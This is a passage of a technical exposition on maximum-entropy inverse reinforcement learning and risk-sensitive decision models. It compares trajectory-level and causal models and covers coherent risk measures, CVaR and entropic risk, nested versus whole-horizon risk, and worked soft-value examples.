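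We can check that assumption directly because the example is small. The normalising constant is 1.368 if the coin lands well and 0.386 if it lands badly, a factor of 3.5. The exact average gives a 39% chance of gambling, compared with 58% for the approximation. Even the exact version is a strange model of a person, because it matches an agent who sees how the coin will land before choosing. Such an agent gambles 73% of the time when the coin will land well and 5% of the time when it will land badly.

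The approximation did not affect the paper's main application. The Pittsburgh road network was deterministic, so a driver who turned left always ended up on the road to the left. The taxi results therefore support both models equally and are not evidence of how either one handles risk.

In *Human Behavior Modeling with Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues call their 2008 treatment of random transitions approximate and propose an exact one. They maximise the entropy of the path distribution relative to an "uncontrolled" distribution, which consists of the transition probabilities alone. Their recursion has an expectation over next states inside the exponent. The paper prints this as an expectation of Z, but it has to be of log Z to agree with the paper's formula for deterministic environments. With that correction, the recursion is the same as the causal one.

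Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021), in *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start from the same objective and reach the opposite result. They regard the 2008 argument for random transitions as heuristic and want a rigorous one. Let q(path) be the product of the transition probabilities along a path. They look for the distribution p that minimises the divergence

Σ p(path) log[p(path)/q(path)],

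subject to matching the expert's average features. Setting the derivative to zero gives p(path) ∝ q(path) exp(−cost), which is the 2008 formula with no approximation. The two papers disagree because of what they allow to vary. If the transitions must keep their true probabilities, they cancel from the divergence and leave minus the causal entropy. Snoswell and colleagues minimise over all path distributions, including those in which a fair coin lands well 98% of the time.

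They defend the model by arguing that it stays as close to the environment's dynamics as the feature constraints allow. They add that its policy can change over time and that it normalises over whole behaviours instead of separately at each state. The derivation is correct, and it clarifies the link to relative-entropy IRL, which uses the same divergence but includes a baseline policy in q. However, the causal model shares the last two advantages, since its policy can also vary with time and its soft values carry the effect of later choices back to earlier ones. The standard model's dynamics are only as close to the true dynamics as the constraints allow, and the remaining difference causes the risk-seeking.

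It also undermines the guarantee that matching the expert's features matches the expert's expected cost, because the trajectory-level model matches features using outcome probabilities that are more favourable than the real ones. In the example, the model's expected cost is 0.461, but an agent following the model's policy with a real coin would average 1.581.

Software for the 2008 model also may not compute the model's path distribution. Snoswell and colleagues found that the published algorithms only approximate the quantities needed for learning, and the original authors confirmed this. One cause is that the 2008 pseudocode uses the optimistic recursion in its backward pass but the true transition probabilities in its forward pass. In the example, the agent would gamble 58% of the time and lose half of those gambles. Snoswell and colleagues report that an exact algorithm improves reward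 learning, but "exact" here means that it matches the optimistic path distribution. Two programs described as implementing the 2008 model can therefore fit different costs to the same demonstrations.

### What a "MaxEnt IRL baseline" could mean

The term "MaxEnt IRL baseline" is ambiguous about the baseline's attitude to risk unless the environment is deterministic. Suppose a risk-neutral person with β = 1 takes the gamble 27% of the time. A trajectory-level baseline with the correct costs predicts 58%. Replacing it with the causal model would raise the average log-likelihood by about 0.20 per decision, a large gain for a choice between two actions. A risk-averse model could achieve much of the same gain even though the person is risk-neutral.

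Fitting the costs does not reliably solve this. If the analyst can adjust only the cost of losing, no value will bring the predicted rate below 57.6%. If the analyst can add a separate charge for gambling, a charge of 1.325 reproduces the person's choices exactly. The baseline then looks accurate, but the charge corrects for the model's optimism and does not reflect the person's preferences, so it would be wrong for a gamble with different odds.

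Recent papers use the name for both models. Alkır and colleagues have "Maximum Entropy" in their title but state that they use causal entropy. *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* (2025) applies the label "MaxEnt-IRL" to a recursion with the expected next value, which is also the causal model. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites the 2008 paper for its version of the method but defines it with the entropy of the policy, which is again the causal form. Rawat and Rust explain the difference clearly, but elsewhere in their survey they attribute the causal model to the 2008 taxi study.

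Other papers leave the transition probabilities out of the path formula. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (Shah, Lisowska and colleagues, 2026) does this, but tests its method on a deterministic grid, where the omission is harmless. *Hyperbolic Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the same formula and states that the framework handles randomness in the environment. Taken literally and summed over the three possible paths in the safe-or-gamble example, that formula gives a 73% chance of gambling. It is more optimistic than the 2008 version because it does not weight lucky paths by their probability.

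*Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference* (2025) contains both models. It defines the expert as an agent who maximises expected reward plus policy entropy, but then gives the 2008 path formula, including transition probabilities, as the likelihood of that expert's behaviour. When transitions are random, the two models describe different experts. The first would gamble 27% of the time and the second 58%.

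## What is a conditional risk measure, and why is it applied stage by stage?

The trajectory-level model is risk-seeking by accident. To model an attitude to risk deliberately, we replace the expectation with a risk measure ρ, which turns an uncertain cost Z into a single number. Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, suggest treating this number as a deposit. A regulator might let a robot operate only if its owner sets aside enough money to cover what the robot may cost. For the gamble between 0 and 4 at even odds, a risk-neutral regulator would ask for the expected cost of 2, and an extremely cautious one would ask for the worst case of 4. Most risk-averse measures fall in between.

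In a task with several steps, we can apply a risk measure once to the total cost, or apply it at every step to the costs still to come. The two methods give the same value for the expectation but not for most other risk measures.

### The coherence axioms

Some plausible rules for assessing risk give absurd results. One rule popular in robotics adds the variance of the cost to its mean. Majumdar and Pavone compare two controllers in four equally likely conditions. The first costs 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the second costs 2, 2, 3 and 4. The first never costs more than the second, but it scores 3.75 and the second scores 3.4375, so a robot that minimises this score picks the worse controller. The second controller's extra cost in the best condition reduces the variance by more than it raises the mean.

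Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed four properties that a sensible measure should have, and called a measure with all four "coherent". In terms of costs, they are:

1. Monotonicity: if Z ≤ Z′ in every outcome, then ρ(Z) ≤ ρ(Z′). An option that never costs more is no riskier.
2. Translation invariance: ρ(Z + c) = ρ(Z) + c for any fixed c. A certain charge adds exactly its own amount.
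3. Positive homogeneity: ρ(kZ) = kρ(Z) for any k ≥ 0. Doubling every cost doubles the risk.
4. Subadditivity: ρ(Z + Z′) ≤ ρ(Z) + ρ(Z′). Taking two risks together is no worse than the sum of the two taken separately, because one may turn out well when the other turns out badly.

The mean-plus-variance rule violates monotonicity. Majumdar and Pavone say it also violates translation invariance, but Rigter (2022), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, correctly notes that it satisfies this property, because adding a constant to the cost raises the mean by that constant and leaves the variance unchanged.

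Monotonicity is hard to dispute. Translation invariance is a stronger assumption about people than it looks, because it rules out anyone who becomes more cautious after a large loss. Positive homogeneity is more controversial. Majumdar and Pavone defend it as a change of units, but it also applies when the stakes themselves change. Föllmer and Weber (2015), in *The Axiomatic Approach to Risk Measures for Capital Determination*, find it questionable that, under this axiom, an acceptable financial position stays acceptable however much an investor scales it up. They prefer the wider class of convex risk measures, which still favour diversification without requiring positive homogeneity.

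Subadditivity suits an investor who can spread money over several assets. Its meaning is less clear for a humanoid robot whose cost has separate terms for leaning over and for looking away from its target. The robot cannot stay upright and watch the target as separate tasks, so the sum of their individual risks has no obvious interpretation. Majumdar and Pavone raise this example against their own proposal and leave open whether to abandon the axiom for such tasks.

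Value-at-risk (VaR), a widely used measure, is the smallest threshold that the cost exceeds with probability at most α. It is not subadditive. Suppose each of two independent machines has a 4% chance of a breakdown that costs 100. At α = 5%, each machine has a VaR of 0, but the chance of at least one breakdown is 7.84%, so the pair has a VaR of 100. VaR also does not measure the size of rare losses. If a breakdown cost a million, each machine would still have a VaR of 0. Majumdar and Pavone report that in 2014 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision changed its market-risk guidelines to replace VaR with a coherent alternative, conditional value-at-risk.

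### The worst case over a set of distributions

The four axioms have a surprisingly concrete consequence. When there are finitely many outcomes ω, a risk measure is coherent if and only if we can write it as

ρ(Z) = max Σ q(ω) Z(ω),

where the maximum runs over a closed, convex set of probability distributions q. This set is the risk envelope. A coherent agent therefore assesses a cost by its expected value under the least favourable distribution in the envelope.

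Such a formula satisfies the axioms because each expectation satisfies all four and taking the maximum preserves them. Subadditivity holds because the maximum for Z + Z′ uses the same distribution for both costs, while the separate maxima for Z and Z′ can use different ones, so their sum is at least as large. Conversely, by a standard fact about convex functions, positive homogeneity and subadditivity make ρ the maximum of a set of weighted sums of the costs. Monotonicity rules out negative weights, and translation invariance makes the weights add up to one, so they are probabilities.

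In the running gamble, the envelope is a range of probabilities for the cost of 4. If the range is from 0.375 to 0.625, the agent assesses the gamble at 0.625 × 4 = 2.5. If we swap the costs of the two outcomes, the assessment is still 2.5, because the extra weight moves to the outcome that is now worse. An agent who believes that the outcome that originally cost 4 has a probability of 0.625 has an envelope with a single member, and its assessment would fall from 2.5 to 1.5 after the swap.

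Singh and colleagues chose coherent measures partly because an envelope can represent two attitudes. A person may know the odds and give extra weight to bad outcomes, or may be unsure of the odds and guard against the least favourable ones. The second attitude resolves Ellsberg's puzzle about the two urns. If failing to win the $10 counts as a cost of 10, a bet on either colour from the first urn, whose odds are known to be even, has an assessed cost of 5. If the person thinks the share of red balls in the second urn could be anywhere from 40% to 60%, a bet on either colour fails 60% of the time in the worst case, so its assessed cost is 6. The person therefore prefers the first urn for both bets. These preferences are consistent because the worst case for a bet on red is a different distribution from the worst case for a bet on black.

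This explanation works only because the unknown urn has a wider envelope. Many risk measures are law-invariant, meaning they depend only on the probability distribution of the cost. If we assign even odds to both urns, a law-invariant measure gives them the same value, however cautious it is. To capture doubt about probabilities, the analyst must therefore specify the envelope in some other way or, as Singh and colleagues do, learn it from behaviour.

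### Conditional value-at-risk

The best-known coherent measure is conditional value-at-risk (CVaR). At level α, it is the average cost over the worst fraction α of outcomes. Its envelope contains every distribution that satisfies

q(ω) ≤ p(ω)/α for every outcome ω,

where p is the true distribution. To compute CVaR, we give the costliest outcome as much probability as its cap allows, then do the same for the next costliest, until the probabilities add up to one.

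Each outcome of the running gamble has probability ½. At level 1 the cap is 0.5, so the probabilities cannot change and the assessed cost is the expectation, 2. At level 0.8 the cap is 0.625 and the assessed cost is 2.5. At level 0.5 the cap is 1, so all the weight can go on the cost of 4, and CVaR equals the worst case. At level 0.625 the assessed cost is 3.2, the same value that the risk-averse agent described earlier gave the gamble.

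A common textbook formula defines CVaR as the average of all costs at or above the corresponding VaR. This is correct for continuous distributions, but it can be wrong when there are only a few possible costs. In our gamble at level 0.8, the VaR is 0, so the formula averages both outcomes and gives 2 instead of 2.5.

The true distribution always satisfies the caps, so CVaR is never below the expected cost and cannot describe a risk-seeking agent. Majumdar and Pavone recommend adding law invariance to the original four axioms, along with a rule that diversification brings no benefit when two costs always rise and fall together. The measures that satisfy all six axioms are exactly the weighted averages of CVaR at different levels.

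### Entropic risk

Entropic risk comes from an older tradition. Howard and Matheson applied it to decision processes in 1972. For a parameter λ, it is

ρ(Z) = (1/λ) log E[exp(λZ)].

The entropic risk measure is risk-averse for positive λ and risk-seeking for negative λ, and it approaches the expectation as λ approaches zero. Mortensen and Talebi (2026), in *Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs*, derive it as a certainty equivalent, which is the sure amount that an agent with exponential utility values as much as the gamble.

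Doubling the stakes shows how it differs from a coherent measure:

| Risk measure | Gamble between 0 and 4 | Gamble between 0 and 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Expectation | 2 | 4 |
| CVaR at level 0.8 | 2.5 | 5 |
| CVaR at level 0.5 | 4 | 8 |
| Entropic risk, λ = 1 | 3.325 | 7.307 |
| Entropic risk, λ = −1 | 0.675 | 0.693 |

Entropic risk fails positive homogeneity, since doubling the costs raises it from 3.325 to 7.307, which is more than double. This matters when the stakes themselves change, but not when only the units do, because we can then halve λ whenever we double the numbers.

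For positive λ, entropic risk is still a convex measure, and it has its own worst-case formula. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, gives it for rewards. For costs it becomes

ρ(Z) = max { E_q[Z] − (1/λ) KL(q, p) },

where the maximum runs over all distributions q and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The formula has a penalty for moving away from the true probabilities instead of a fixed limit. With λ = 1, the worst distribution raises the chance of losing the gamble from 50% to 98.2%. The expected cost becomes 3.928, and subtracting a penalty of 0.603 gives 3.325. This is the mirror image of the trajectory-level agent, which shifts the odds towards winning.

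Singh and colleagues object to entropic risk because of Rabin's (2000) calibration theorem, which shows that in expected utility theory, even slight caution about moderate sums implies unrealistic caution about large ones. For example, under exponential utility, a person who declines a coin toss between losing $100 and winning $110 must have a λ of at least about 0.0009 per dollar. With that λ, the person must also decline any coin toss that could lose them $800, even if they could win a billion dollars.

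A coherent measure avoids the excessive caution about large stakes that entropic risk produces. Declining the smaller bet means only that the person gives the loss a weight of at least 0.524, and someone with a weight of 0.524 would accept a toss between losing $800 and winning $1,000. But a coherent measure doesn't allow caution to grow with the stakes, so an agent who accepts a toss for pennies must accept the same terms for a fortune.

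### Applying risk at each stage

A conditional risk measure assesses next-stage costs given what the agent knows at the current stage. Its value can therefore depend on the agent's situation. (The "conditional" in conditional value-at-risk has a different meaning. As Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes*, warn, CVaR is an ordinary measure of a single uncertain cost, although we can use it to build a conditional one.)

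For a sequence of costs c₀, c₁, c₂ and so on, the nested assessment is

c₀ + ρ₀(c₁ + ρ₁(c₂ + …)),

where ρₜ uses the information available at stage t. We start with the innermost term and work outwards. Ruszczyński (2010), in *Risk-averse dynamic programming for Markov decision processes*, developed this idea for Markov decision processes. In that setting, the conditional measure depends on the past only through the current state and action, and the best achievable value satisfies a risk-averse version of the usual Bellman equation:

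V(s) = min { c(s, a) + γ ρ(V(s′) | s, a) }.

The minimum is over actions, and ρ( · | s, a) is applied to the value of the uncertain next state. An ordinary minimum is right for an agent who always takes the best action, but a Boltzmann agent needs a softmin.

If the measure is coherent, each state and action has its own envelope, and ρ(V(s′) | s, a) is the highest expected next value over that envelope. The agent behaves as if an opponent chose the transition probabilities at every step. Grand-Clément shows that this problem is the same as a robust Markov decision process, in which the planner knows only a set of possible transition probabilities and plans for the worst one. For CVaR, the opponent can multiply the probability of any next state by at most 1/α.

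Repeated passes converge to a single solution, as they do in the risk-neutral case. If two value functions V and W differ by at most δ in every state, monotonicity and translation invariance give

ρ(V) ≤ ρ(W + δ) = ρ(W) + δ,

and the same holds with V and W exchanged, so discounting shrinks the error on each pass as before. The argument does not use the other two axioms, so it also covers entropic risk.

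Evaluating a fixed policy is harder than in the risk-neutral case because the worst distribution changes with the values, so the equations are no longer linear. *Semismooth Newton Methods for Risk-Averse Markov Decision Processes* (Gargiani, Micheli and colleagues, 2025) shows that risk-averse policy iteration, which alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it, is a form of Newton's method. This helps explain why it converges in fewer steps than repeated passes.

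### Nested and whole-horizon risk

One alternative is to apply the risk measure once, to the total cost of the task. Suppose an agent incurs two independent costs, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and uses CVaR at level 0.5. The total is 0 with probability ¼, 1 with probability ½ and 2 with probability ¼. The worst half of the outcomes is all the 2s and half of the 1s, so the CVaR of the total is 1.5.

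To compute the nested assessment, we start with the second cost, which has a CVaR of 1 whatever the first cost was. Before the first cost, the agent therefore faces either 0 + 1 or 1 + 1. The worst half is 2, so the nested assessment equals the worst possible total.

The difference comes from the envelopes. Whole-horizon CVaR at level 0.5 can at most double the probability of any complete path, while nested CVaR can double it at each step, and so quadruple it over two steps. The gap grows with the length of the task. With ten such costs, the CVaR of the total is about 6.23, but the nested value is 10, a total that occurs less than once in a thousand runs.

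Nested CVaR also depends on when the agent learns the outcomes. An agent who sees both costs at once assesses them at 1.5, while an agent who sees them one after the other assesses them at 2, although the total has the same distribution. Splitting each step of a simulation in two can therefore make the agent more cautious even if α stays the same, so we cannot directly compare values of α estimated with different step lengths.

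The main argument for nesting is time consistency. Shapiro and Pichler (2016), in *Time and Dynamic Consistency of Risk Averse Stochastic Programs*, trace it to Bellman's principle that the agent should not need to change its original policy at later stages. They note that the principle is vague until we say how the agent will judge its options at those stages. Majumdar and Pavone give a precise condition for risk measures. If two plans have the same costs up to some stage, and one is no riskier than the other from then on in every possible situation, that plan must also be no riskier at the start.

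Whole-horizon CVaR can violate this condition. Suppose a fair coin either lands heads, which costs the agent 10 and ends the task, or lands tails, which gives the agent a choice between a sure cost of 3 and the gamble between 0 and 4. The agent uses CVaR at level 0.75. Before the toss, the worst 75% of outcomes includes every case of heads and the worse half of the cases of tails. Planning to take the sure cost gives

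(0.5 × 10 + 0.25 × 3)/0.75 ≈ 7.67,

and planning to gamble gives 8, so the agent plans to take the sure cost. But if the coin lands tails and the agent applies the same level to what remains, the gamble has an assessed cost of only 2.67, and the agent now prefers it to the sure cost of 3. A nested assessment avoids this conflict because the value from the later stage is the one that enters the earlier calculation.

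A whole-horizon agent can also stick to its plan, but it needs to remember more than the current state. *Markov Decision Processes with Average‐Value‐at‐Risk criteria* (2011) reduces the problem of minimising CVaR ("average value-at-risk" is another name for it) to an ordinary decision process with an enlarged state. We can see why from the formula

CVaR(Z) = min { w + E[max(Z − w, 0)]/α },

where the minimum runs over thresholds w. For a fixed w, the agent only has to minimise the expected cost in excess of w, and to do this it needs to keep track of how much cost it has already incurred. The planner then searches for the best threshold. An analyst who models an expert this way has to allow the expert to act differently in the same state depending on past costs.

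Whole-horizon CVaR is easy to interpret because it is the average cost of the worst runs. Majumdar and Pavone recommend the nested form for sequential tasks but concede that it is harder to interpret, and Rigter adds that it can be much more conservative. Mortensen and Talebi treat the two as separate modelling choices. A whole-horizon agent may enter a dangerous state as long as the risk of the entire run stays acceptable, whereas a nested agent is cautious at every step. Most of these arguments are about how a machine should assess risk, and they do not show which form better describes a human expert.

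Entropic risk avoids the choice when there is no discounting. The exponential of a sum is a product, so we can average over the last cost first, then the one before it, and get the same result as evaluating the total cost at once. For the two costs of 0 or 1, both methods give 1.240 at λ = 1. Grand-Clément notes that, under fairly general assumptions, only entropic risk and its limiting cases, the expectation and the worst case, are both law-invariant and compatible with nesting. If we also require coherence, only the expectation and the worst case remain. A coherent measure between these extremes must therefore give up either stage-by-stage consistency or law invariance.

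With discounting, the whole-horizon and nested assessments no longer agree. A discount factor multiplies the cost at stage t by γᵗ, which has the same effect on whole-horizon entropic risk as reducing λ to λγᵗ for that stage. The agent is then almost risk-neutral about the distant future, and its best action in a given state can depend on the time. The nested version keeps λ constant, so its best policy depends only on the state. With γ = 0.5 and λ = 1, the two-cost example has a whole-horizon assessment of 0.901 and a nested one of 0.930.

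The nested version can be very hard to learn from samples. Mortensen and Talebi prove that, when the reward at each step lies between 0 and 1, the number of simulated transitions any algorithm needs to find a near-optimal policy grows exponentially with |λ|/(1 − γ) in the worst case. This exponential growth does not occur in the risk-neutral problem.

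## What changes in the soft-value recursion when a risk measure replaces the expectation?

Ruszczyński's risk-averse Bellman equation describes an agent who always takes the best action. To describe a Boltzmann agent, we replace the minimum over actions with a softmin and keep the risk measure:

Q(s, a) = c(s, a) + γ ρ(V(s′) | s, a),

V(s) = −(1/β) log Σ exp(−βQ(s, a)),

π(a | s) = exp(−β[Q(s, a) − V(s)]).

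The risk measure ρ replaces the expectation in the causal model's soft-value recursion, and nothing else changes. The recursion reduces to the causal model's when ρ is the expectation, and to Ruszczyński's equation as β grows without limit.

### A two-stage example

An agent with β = 1 chooses between a safe action and a risky action. The safe action costs 1 and ends the task. The risky action costs 0 and leads with equal probability to state G or state B. In G, the agent has one action that costs 0 and one that costs 1. In B, it has two actions that each cost 4. There is no discounting.

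Backward recursion gives soft values of −log(1 + e⁻¹) = −0.313 for G and 4 − log 2 = 3.307 for B. The expectation averages these two values, whereas CVaR at level 0.5 puts all the weight on B.

| | Expectation | CVaR at level 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Assessed cost of the risky action | 1.497 | 3.307 |
| Probability of the risky action | 0.378 | 0.091 |
| Soft value at the start | 0.525 | 0.905 |
| Probability of the cheaper action in G | 0.731 | 0.731 |

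The last row is the same in both columns because nothing in G is uncertain. The risk measure changes only choices with uncertain outcomes, whereas changing β would also change the choice in G.

### The version in the driving study

Singh and colleagues use a slightly different form. In their model, the driver chooses a 1.5-second sequence of steering and pedal inputs, and the car in front may change its manoeuvre partway through. Part of the current stage's cost is therefore uncertain, and the risk measure has to cover it as well:

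Q(s, a) = ρ(C(s, a, w) + V(s′)),

where w is the other car's manoeuvre, which also affects the next state s′. The driver looks a fixed number of stages ahead and does not discount.

If the current cost is certain, translation invariance lets us move it outside ρ, and the two forms agree. If it is uncertain, we need to apply ρ to the sum. Suppose the risky action costs an extra 1 when it leads to G. The CVaR of the sum at level 0.5 is still 3.307, because B remains the worse outcome. Applying CVaR to each part separately would give 1 + 3.307 = 4.307, which adds the extra cost of reaching G to the cost of reaching B, even though the action cannot lead to both.

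The equations in the paper also mix two levels of randomness. The probability of the driver's current choice depends on β, but the softmin over later choices omits β, which amounts to setting it to 1. In our example, with an ordinary expectation, using β = 5 throughout gives the risky action a probability of 0.009. Using β = 5 for the current choice and 1 for later ones raises the probability to 0.077, because the later entropy bonuses are then five times too large relative to the current one. For their experiments, Singh and colleagues replaced this softmin with a weighted average that includes β, but that average has problems too.

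### Why the values still converge

For an agent who always takes the best action, the recursion converges because ρ is monotone and translation-invariant. These properties ensure that if two guesses at the soft values differ by at most δ in every state, the costs-to-go computed from them differ by at most γδ.

The softmin has the same two properties. Raising one action's cost never lowers the softmin, and adding a constant to every action's cost adds that constant to the softmin. The new soft values therefore also differ by at most γδ. Each pass multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so the recursion is a contraction and has exactly one solution.

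The argument needs only these two properties, so it covers even value-at-risk. It does not cover the mean-plus-variance rule, which is not monotone. We don't need the argument in a task with a fixed number of steps, because a single backward pass computes every value.

### A game against nature

A coherent risk measure equals the worst expected cost over its risk envelope, and a softmin equals the lowest achievable mean cost minus an entropy bonus. Putting these two facts together gives

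V(s) = min max { Σ π(a) [c(s, a) + γ Σ q(s′ | a) V(s′)] − H(π)/β },

where the minimum is over the agent's policy π in state s and the maximum is over the distributions q in the envelope. The agent therefore plays a game against an opponent, usually called nature, who chooses the transition probabilities. The agent minimises cost minus an entropy bonus, and nature maximises it.

Nature sees which action the agent has taken, then chooses the distribution that gives the highest expected soft value for that action. Its choice does not depend on how often the agent takes the action. Zhang, Hu and Li (2023), in *Soft Robust MDPs and Risk-Sensitive MDPs*, prove a similar equivalence for all convex risk measures, with a penalty on nature's choices in place of a fixed envelope. Their agent receives no entropy bonus, but adding one would not change nature's problem.

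Because nature moves after the agent randomises, the agent gains nothing from randomising except the entropy bonus. In the earlier Ellsberg example, a person thinks that between 40% and 60% of the balls in the second urn are red, and losing the bet costs 10. A bet on either colour has an assessed cost of 6, compared with 5 for the urn with known odds. If the person tossed a fair coin to choose the colour, they would lose exactly half the time whatever is in the urn. But in the recursion nature moves after the coin toss, so each bet still has an assessed cost of 6, and so does the coin toss.

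The recursion also doesn't penalise the agent for randomising, because it takes an ordinary expectation over the agent's own actions and applies the risk measure only to what happens next. Zhang and colleagues point out that this differs from Ruszczyński's original definition when the policy is random, because his risk measure also covers the action. In the equivalent game for his definition, the distributions available to nature generally depend on the agent's policy.

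### Feature matching no longer gives the policy

In the causal model, the Boltzmann policy is the most random policy that matches the expert's average features. This is no longer true with a risk measure, because the slope of the soft value with respect to a cost weight becomes the expected feature total under nature's distribution. Under that distribution, the risky action in our example always leads to B, although with a real coin it would lead there half the time.

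We can check this by comparing the CVaR agent with a risk-neutral agent that has the same average cost. With a real coin, that cost is 1.103, which the risk-neutral agent matches at β ≈ 2.59. The risk-neutral agent's causal entropy is slightly higher, at 0.370 compared with 0.362. If total cost is the only feature, the maximum-causal-entropy principle selects the risk-neutral agent. The two agents choose the risky action about equally often (9% and 10% of the time), but once in G, the CVaR agent takes the costlier action 27% of the time, compared with 7% for the risk-neutral agent.

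The forecasting guarantee is also lost, because it applies only to the policy that maximises entropy for the given averages. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that maximum-entropy IRL was originally motivated by feature matching. They keep the exponential form because it has worked well without that motivation, particularly when demonstrations are noisy. The risk-sensitive model is still a well-defined probability model that we can fit and test, but its support has to come from data, because the argument for the risk-neutral model does not extend to it.

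### Risk measures applied to soft values

The risk measure is applied to the soft values of the next states, not directly to their costs. Soft values include entropy bonuses for choices the agent has not made yet, and these bonuses can change which outcome counts as the worst. With β = 1, a state with three actions that each cost 2 has a soft value of 2 − log 3 ≈ 0.901, while a state with a single action that costs 1 has a soft value of 1. A risk-averse agent will therefore guard against the state that costs 1, even though the other state always costs twice as much.

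Whether this is reasonable depends on what the randomness represents. In the economic interpretation, each action carries a private benefit, so having three options helps the agent. If the randomness represents mistakes, the agent gains nothing from having more options, and the model underestimates the danger.

Duplicating actions has a larger effect in the risk-sensitive model than in the risk-neutral one. If the analyst lists each of the two actions in B twice, the soft value of B falls from 3.307 to 2.614, so B looks less risky even though every action there still costs 4. The probability of the risky action rises from 0.378 to 0.463 under the expectation, which multiplies its odds by √2, and from 0.091 to 0.166 under CVaR, which multiplies them by 2. In general, without discounting, doubling the list of actions in a next state multiplies the odds by 2^q, where q is the weight that the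 risk measure puts on that state. A risk-averse agent puts more weight on bad states, so its behaviour depends more on how the analyst lists the actions there.

Singh and colleagues avoid the simplest form of this problem by giving the driver the same set of input sequences in every situation. But the bonus still varies, from its maximum of (log n)/β when all n sequences lead to equally costly crashes to nearly zero when one sequence is far better than the rest.

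One remedy is to subtract (log n)/β from the entropy bonus, where n is the number of actions in the state. The soft value of B then stays at 4 however many times the analyst copies its actions. The probability of the risky action becomes 0.233 under the expectation and 0.047 under CVaR. The subtraction does not help if the analyst copies only some of the actions in a state.

*Planning with Information-Processing Constraints and Model Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (Grau-Moya, Leibfried and colleagues, 2016) uses a more flexible version that penalises the agent for departing from a default policy. If the default policy splits an action's probability between two copies of it, the copies together count as one action.

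### Entropic risk and the two older models

If ρ is the entropic risk measure, the recursion without discounting becomes

Q(s, a) = c(s, a) + (1/λ) log E[exp(λV(s′))],

with V the softmin as before. Two parameters now describe the agent: β sets how consistently it chooses, and λ sets its attitude to risk. The causal model is the limit λ = 0. Setting λ = −β gives the trajectory-level model, whose risk-seeking came from treating the environment's moves like the agent's own. Positive values of λ give risk-averse agents.

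In the two-stage example with β = 1, the results are:

| λ | Assessed cost of the risky action | Probability of choosing it |
|---|---|---|
| −1 (trajectory-level model) | 0.353 | 0.656 |
| −0.5 | 0.770 | 0.557 |
| 0 (causal model) | 1.497 | 0.378 |
| 0.5 | 2.224 | 0.227 |
| 1 | 2.640 | 0.162 |
| No upper limit | 3.307 | 0.091 |

The last row is the worst case, which for this coin toss is the same as CVaR at level 0.5.

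Ito and Kashima (2024), in *Risk-Sensitive Control as Inference with Rényi Divergence*, derive this family differently for β = 1. Like Levine, they look for the policy closest to the distribution over paths given that every step passed. Levine measures closeness with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Ito and Kashima use the Rényi divergence, which includes Kullback–Leibler as a special case, and find that the Rényi parameter acts as λ. Their proof covers every λ above −1, and as λ approaches −1 the policy approaches that of the trajectory-level model.

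Their agent minimises the entropic risk of total cost plus log π, so in principle its risk measure covers its own random actions. Yet the recursion is identical to the one above, which averages over those actions neutrally. This is because, under a Boltzmann policy, Q(s, a) + (1/β) log π(a | s) equals V(s) for every action, which is the identity we used to derive the soft value. The total is the same whichever action the agent draws, so its randomness creates no risk. This is why Ito and Kashima find that, in a deterministic environment, the policy is the same for every λ.

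They also solve the case of a linear system with quadratic costs and Gaussian noise. The agent's average action equals the classical risk-sensitive controller's action, and the Boltzmann rule adds random variation around it. According to their formula, this variation shrinks as the agent becomes more risk-averse, even when β is fixed.

The choice of entropy matters more than in the risk-neutral case. Ito and Kashima also try Rényi entropy instead of log π inside the risk measure. The policy is still Boltzmann in the costs-to-go with β = 1, but the soft value now uses an inverse temperature of 1 − λ. At λ = 0.5, the soft value of B is 2.614 instead of 3.307. "Maximum entropy with entropic risk" can therefore refer to two different models.

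The trajectory-level model's recursion is linear in z(s) = exp(−βV(s)), so we can solve it with linear algebra. In the example, z is 1.368 for G and 0.037 for B, so at the start it is 0.368 + ½(1.368 + 0.037) = 1.070. Other values of λ give a linear recursion only in a deterministic environment, where λ has no effect.

Discounting removes this advantage, because the average of z over the next states is raised to the power γ. Thoppe, Prashanth and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Exponential Utility*, study a related power-law recursion for an agent who always takes the best action. They prove that it has a single solution and identify that solution with the expected exponential utility of the discounted total. This is correct for deterministic transitions, but with random transitions the solution is the nested assessment, which differs because averaging before raising to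 the power γ gives a different result from averaging afterwards. Enders, Harrison and Schiffer (2024), in *Risk-Sensitive Soft Actor-Critic for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning under Distribution Shifts*, also swap the order of these operations, but present the result as an approximation that holds for γ close to 1.

### Changing the scale of costs

In the risk-neutral model, multiplying all costs by k and dividing β by k leaves the policy unchanged. Coherent risk measures preserve this property because they are positively homogeneous, meaning ρ(kV) = kρ(V). The softmin of k times the costs at β/k is also k times the original softmin, so every value is multiplied by k and every probability stays the same. We can therefore still fix β at 1 and let the size of the costs determine how consistently the agent chooses.

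Entropic risk is not positively homogeneous, so multiplying costs by k leaves the policy unchanged only if we divide both β and λ by k. Scaling up the costs to fit a more consistent expert, with β and λ fixed, therefore also makes the model more risk-averse. In our example, doubling β from 1 to 2 with λ = 1 lowers the probability of the risky action from 0.162 to 0.019. Doubling all the costs instead lowers it to 0.010. With CVaR at level 0.5, both changes give 0.005.

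The effect is much larger when a bad outcome is rare and very costly. Thoppe and colleagues give an example with γ = 0.9 and λ = 0.1. A safe action has no cost. A risky action earns 1 but has a 1% chance of leading to a state that costs 10 in every later period, for a discounted total of 100. A risk-neutral agent prefers the risky action. The entropic agent assigns it a cost of 47.59, because its worst-case distribution raises the 1% chance to 99.6%.

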